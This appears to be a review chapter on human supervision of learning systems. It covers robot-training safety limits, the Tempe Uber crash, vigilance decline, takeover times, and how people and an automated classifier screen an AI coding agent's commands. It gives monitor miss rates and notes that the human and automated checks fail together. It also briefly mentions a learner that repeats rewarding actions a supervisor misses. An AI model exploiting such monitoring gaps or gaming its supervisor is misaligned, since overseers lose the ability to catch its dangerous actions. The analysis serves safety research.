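HG-DAgger produces a warning signal using fewer resources. It trains several networks and measures how much the actions they choose differ, then sets a threshold based on the disagreement recorded at the person's later takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy crashed about 12 times as often when it started above the threshold as when it started below it. Kelly and colleagues suggested that a car could use this signal to hand control to a more cautious program, but they did not test the handover.

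In ReF-HIL, a person marks states from which the robot can no longer succeed. The learner then values each marked state as if the robot would receive a penalty at every remaining step and never finish the task. The robot therefore learns to avoid the state, but only after reaching it once.

### Forces, collisions and damage

The success rates above measure only how well a robot does its task, so a robot that broke several parts during training can still succeed every time. A person is too slow to prevent a hard contact. If the person needs half a second to react, the robot takes five more actions before the person takes over.

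HIL-SERL leaves this job to a controller that runs 1,000 times a second. The controller acts like a spring and a damper that pull the arm toward its target position, so a distant target would produce a large force. For most tasks, HIL-SERL limits the gap between the arm and its target to Δ, which keeps the force from the spring and damper below

k_p·Δ + 2k_d·Δ·f,

where k_p is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the control frequency. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a gap of 1 cm, the spring part is at most 20 newtons, about the weight of a 2 kg object. The second term covers the extreme case in which the gap swings from one limit to the other within one control cycle. In the Jenga and pan-flipping tasks, the policy commands forces directly, so this limit doesn't apply.

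SiLRI confines the gripper to a box, which measured 7 × 11 × 13 cm for the USB plug. The operators' instructions relied on this box. After the first few attempts, if the robot went badly off course, the operator was to leave it alone until time ran out, unless the same serious error had already happened twice in the same place. This gives the learner useful experience of failure, but a safety supervisor should do the opposite.

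The papers report very little about actual harm.

| System | Protection on the real robot | Harm reported on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Safety driver and virtual obstacles | Virtual collisions and road departures in final tests, but not in training |
| HIL-SERL | Limit on contact force in most tasks | No counts, but the assembled computer started up |
| SiLRI | Limits on position | No counts |
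| GAINS | A person who could take over | No counts, although it counts violations in simulation |
| Q-OIL | Limits on position for the single arm | No counts |
| ReF-HIL | A controller that yields to contact | No counts |

Luo and colleagues say that HIL-SERL's training did not damage the delicate computer parts, and the computer worked, which supports this. None of the papers on robot arms reports the number of collisions or emergency stops, or the highest force during training. The trials therefore show that people and robots finished the sessions and that the robots learned, but not whether a human mentor made learning safer.

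### What small trials leave out

HIL-SERL's twelve policies took about 24 hours to train in total. Even if there were no accidents in that time, the true accident rate could be as high as one every eight hours.

Mistakes in these workspaces could also be undone. If the robot dropped a spoon or missed a socket, a script or a person reset the workspace before the next attempt. The theorems about irreversible environments are meant to hold without such resets.

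These trials also did not test ordinary supervision. SiLRI used one operator per task, except on the T-shaped block, where it compared two, and Q-OIL used one supervisor on its single real arm. Training a SiLRI policy took about an hour, during which the operator watched one robot do one short task and knew that it would often fail. A deployed robot, by contrast, may run for months and hardly ever fail.

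## Records and studies of people supervising automated systems

Methods that rely on a human mentor need someone who can watch for long periods, notice a rare danger and act in time. Studies of drivers, watchkeepers and software developers give some idea of how well people do this. Most of the systems they supervised were not reinforcement learners in training, so the evidence is only about the mentor.

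### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

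| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds off braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
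| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Once it predicted a collision, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. It did not alert the operator during that second. By the start of that second, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

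The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It found no evidence of fatigue or impairment. The show was playing before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the trip. But she had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, which may have made looking away seem harmless.

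Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched hers. In the 11 months up to February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number was probably higher. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

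Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. This was one of several protections Uber had removed that would have mattered most when the operator wasn't looking. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and the company's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

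### Vigilance and reliance on automation

Psychologists call the decline in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research on it, starting with Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, which found a clear decline after the first half hour. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, half of the decline typically happens in the first 15 minutes.

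Researchers disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the usual framework, assumes that every event makes an impression on the observer, who responds if the impression is stronger than a threshold c. Dangerous events make stronger impressions on average than safe ones. Sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the impressions. In the example below, three changes each reduce the share of dangers caught from 93% to 84%.

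| Supervisor | d′ | c | Dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% |
| More reluctant to respond | 3 | 2 | 84% | 2.3% |
| Less able to tell danger from normal events | 2.5 | 1.5 | 84% | 6.7% |
| Not watching 10% of the time | 3 | 1.5 | 84% | 6.0% |

Only false alarms distinguish these explanations, and in many experiments people make almost none. A meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, which Klein and Feltmate summarize, found that sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71, in units of the random variation in the scores. That is a substantial effect, but some of it may be an artifact, because false alarms that are already close to zero can't fall any further, and growing reluctance then looks like a loss of sensitivity. When researchers reanalyzed one large study with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence of lapses and no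 longer found evidence of lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to reject falling sensitivity altogether.

Lapses are especially bad in a safety mentor, because a person who isn't watching misses obvious dangers as easily as subtle ones.

Laboratory tasks probably make supervision look easier than it is. In some classic experiments a target appeared about every two minutes, while someone supervising a good machine may wait weeks for a real danger. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, targets made up between 2% and 36% of events, and people caught a larger share when targets were more common. One explanation is that people expect too many targets at first and respond less often as they learn how rare targets are.

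The NTSB cites evidence that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when it seldom fails, an effect known as automation complacency. This is a serious problem for learning with a mentor, because the mentor has more reason to stop watching closely as the learner improves.

### How long a takeover takes

A supervisor who notices a danger also needs time to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies timed drivers from an alert, or from the start of a critical event, until they braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 2.72 seconds, a car at 45 mph travels about 55 metres, and a robot arm that acts ten times a second takes 27 actions.

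Comparisons within the same study give the best evidence of what changes takeover time.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Receiving an alert instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Hearing an alert instead of only seeing one | −1.41 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

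The figure for hearing an alert comes from five or fewer studies. People take over faster with practice, so experiments with repeated takeovers probably underestimate how long someone would need in a first real emergency.

The average falls within the two to four seconds available in Tempe, so even some attentive drivers might have responded too late. A minority of drivers take much longer than average. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) warn that a system designed around the average can leave these slower drivers without time to avoid a crash. They reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers often allow seven seconds for a takeover, which may be too short for most drivers in real conditions.

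Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used simulators, and only five used real cars. Liang and colleagues note that results from simulators and real cars can differ substantially.

A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher maneuvers and moderately more crashes. This may be partly because drivers react fastest when they have the least time. The review also found that takeover times were longer after urgent requests and shorter in heavy traffic. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in both cases, so neither effect is well established.

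### California's disengagement reports

Since the mid-2010s, California has collected yearly reports from companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads. Companies report the miles driven and each disengagement, which is when automated driving ended because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. Many people use disengagements per mile as a measure of safety.

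The reports can show that a company is testing, how much it drives, and what reasons it gives for disengagements, but not how many dangerous situations the test drivers missed. Suppose one company's car gets into 10 dangerous situations, and its driver catches nine and also takes over 11 times unnecessarily. Another company's car gets into 40, and its driver catches half and never takes over unnecessarily. Both companies report 20 disengagements, but the first driver missed one dangerous situation and the second missed 20.

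A driver who never takes over from a self-driving car records no disengagements, so the car's record looks excellent until it crashes. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because some test on easier roads and each has to judge whether safety required a takeover. Disengagements could fall because the car has improved, its route has become easier or its driver has stopped paying attention.

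The Tempe trip, though outside California, shows how little a count of disengagements can reveal. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later without incident. Her steering 0.02 seconds before the impact also disengaged the system, and a count would treat these two events alike.

Disengagement reports would be more useful if companies also replayed each takeover in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it. This would help identify unnecessary takeovers. To find dangers that supervisors missed, companies would also have to search the rest of the driving data, including trips on which nobody intervened.

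### Approving the actions of AI agents

Many software developers now supervise AI agents. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, a language model edits files and runs commands. With manual approval, the user must allow an action before the model takes it, much as the human blockers in the Atari experiments checked every move.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them dangerous. A user who rejects both, plus 28 harmless requests that don't suit the project, has the same 97% approval rate as one who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves both dangerous ones.

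Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They may read plans more carefully than routine commands, but plans also contain more to disagree with.

To measure how often people miss dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured, and approving the command did no harm. They rejected it in only 13.6% of cases. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

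Testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so time on the task was not the main problem. The rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks like a vigilance decrement.

A company reported these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But the testers' miss rate was 86%, so real users would have to be far more careful than they were for manual approval to offer much protection. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior, but points out that the automated check still misses 11% of the commands.

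Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

Users become less likely to approve each action as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, while The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasizes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are possible,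 because an agent that doesn't stop for approval may take more actions per turn, so users could be interrupting a smaller share of its actions.

The reasons for interrupting give little information about safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The second reason resembles the finding from robot control that people step in when progress stalls.

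Most actions that AI agents take can be corrected later. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents using its public API are irreversible. At that rate, though, an agent that takes 10,000 actions would take about 80 irreversible ones.

### The chance of catching every danger

A supervisor who catches 95% of dangerous actions sounds reliable. But if the supervisor faces 100 such actions and the misses are independent, the chance of catching them all is

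0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%.

If a supervisor misses 5% of dangerous actions, then on average five out of 100 get through. To have a 99% chance of catching all 100, the supervisor could miss no more than about one in 10,000. Anthropic's automated check, with its 89% success rate, would have about a 50% chance of stopping six dangerous commands in a row.

The chance of catching every danger also depends on whether misses are independent. Suppose the 100 dangers are spread evenly over 20 shifts, and the supervisor has a 5% chance of being inattentive for a whole shift but otherwise catches everything. The expected number of misses is still five, but the chance of catching everything rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The misses now come in groups of five, which is worse if several failures together do more damage than the same failures spread out.

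A learner can also make misses more likely by repeating a rewarding action that the supervisor fails to catch, as the Road Runner learner did. The average miss rate is then a poor predictor of what will happen next.

### Countermeasures

Mackworth found that telling people to concentrate had no effect on the decline in vigilance, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it. Klein and Feltmate describe another early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. That is an improvement, but in the laboratory vigilance declines in much less than two hours.

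Planted dangers can provide the feedback that Mackworth found helpful and make targets less rare. They also measure the miss rate directly. A supervisor who catches all 59 of 59 planted dangers has shown, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5%. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 planted dangers without a miss, which is feasible for an automated check but not for most people. The planted dangers must resemble the real ones, or the supervisor may learn to spot the tests.

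Alerts help drivers take over faster, but only if the system recognizes the danger early enough. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. Slower driving gives everyone more time to react, and Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph when it resumed testing. Liang and colleagues recommend predicting how long each driver will need to take over and adding a margin. In the studies they compared, the recommended margin averaged six seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. If an alert comes too early, however, drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

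Uber also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The camera would probably have caught the operator in Tempe, who looked at her phone repeatedly. It can't detect when an operator is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

A second supervisor helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 5% of dangers, both miss 0.25%, and the chance of catching all of 100 dangers rises from 0.6% to 78%. Uber went back to two people per car after the crash, and the NTSB saw this and the camera as a start on fixing the company's poor oversight. But two people in the same car share the same boredom and trust in the system, so the real gain is probably smaller.

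In Anthropic's study, overlapping mistakes reduced the benefit of combining human and automated checks. The automated check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those. They would have rejected about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the automated check's. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

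Another option is to let an automated check handle routine actions and ask people only about the few that matter most. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. People may well examine one important decision more carefully than a request that follows dozens of others, and the 39% rejection rate for plans is consistent with this. But nobody planted dangerous plans in the study, so it doesn't show how many of them users would catch.
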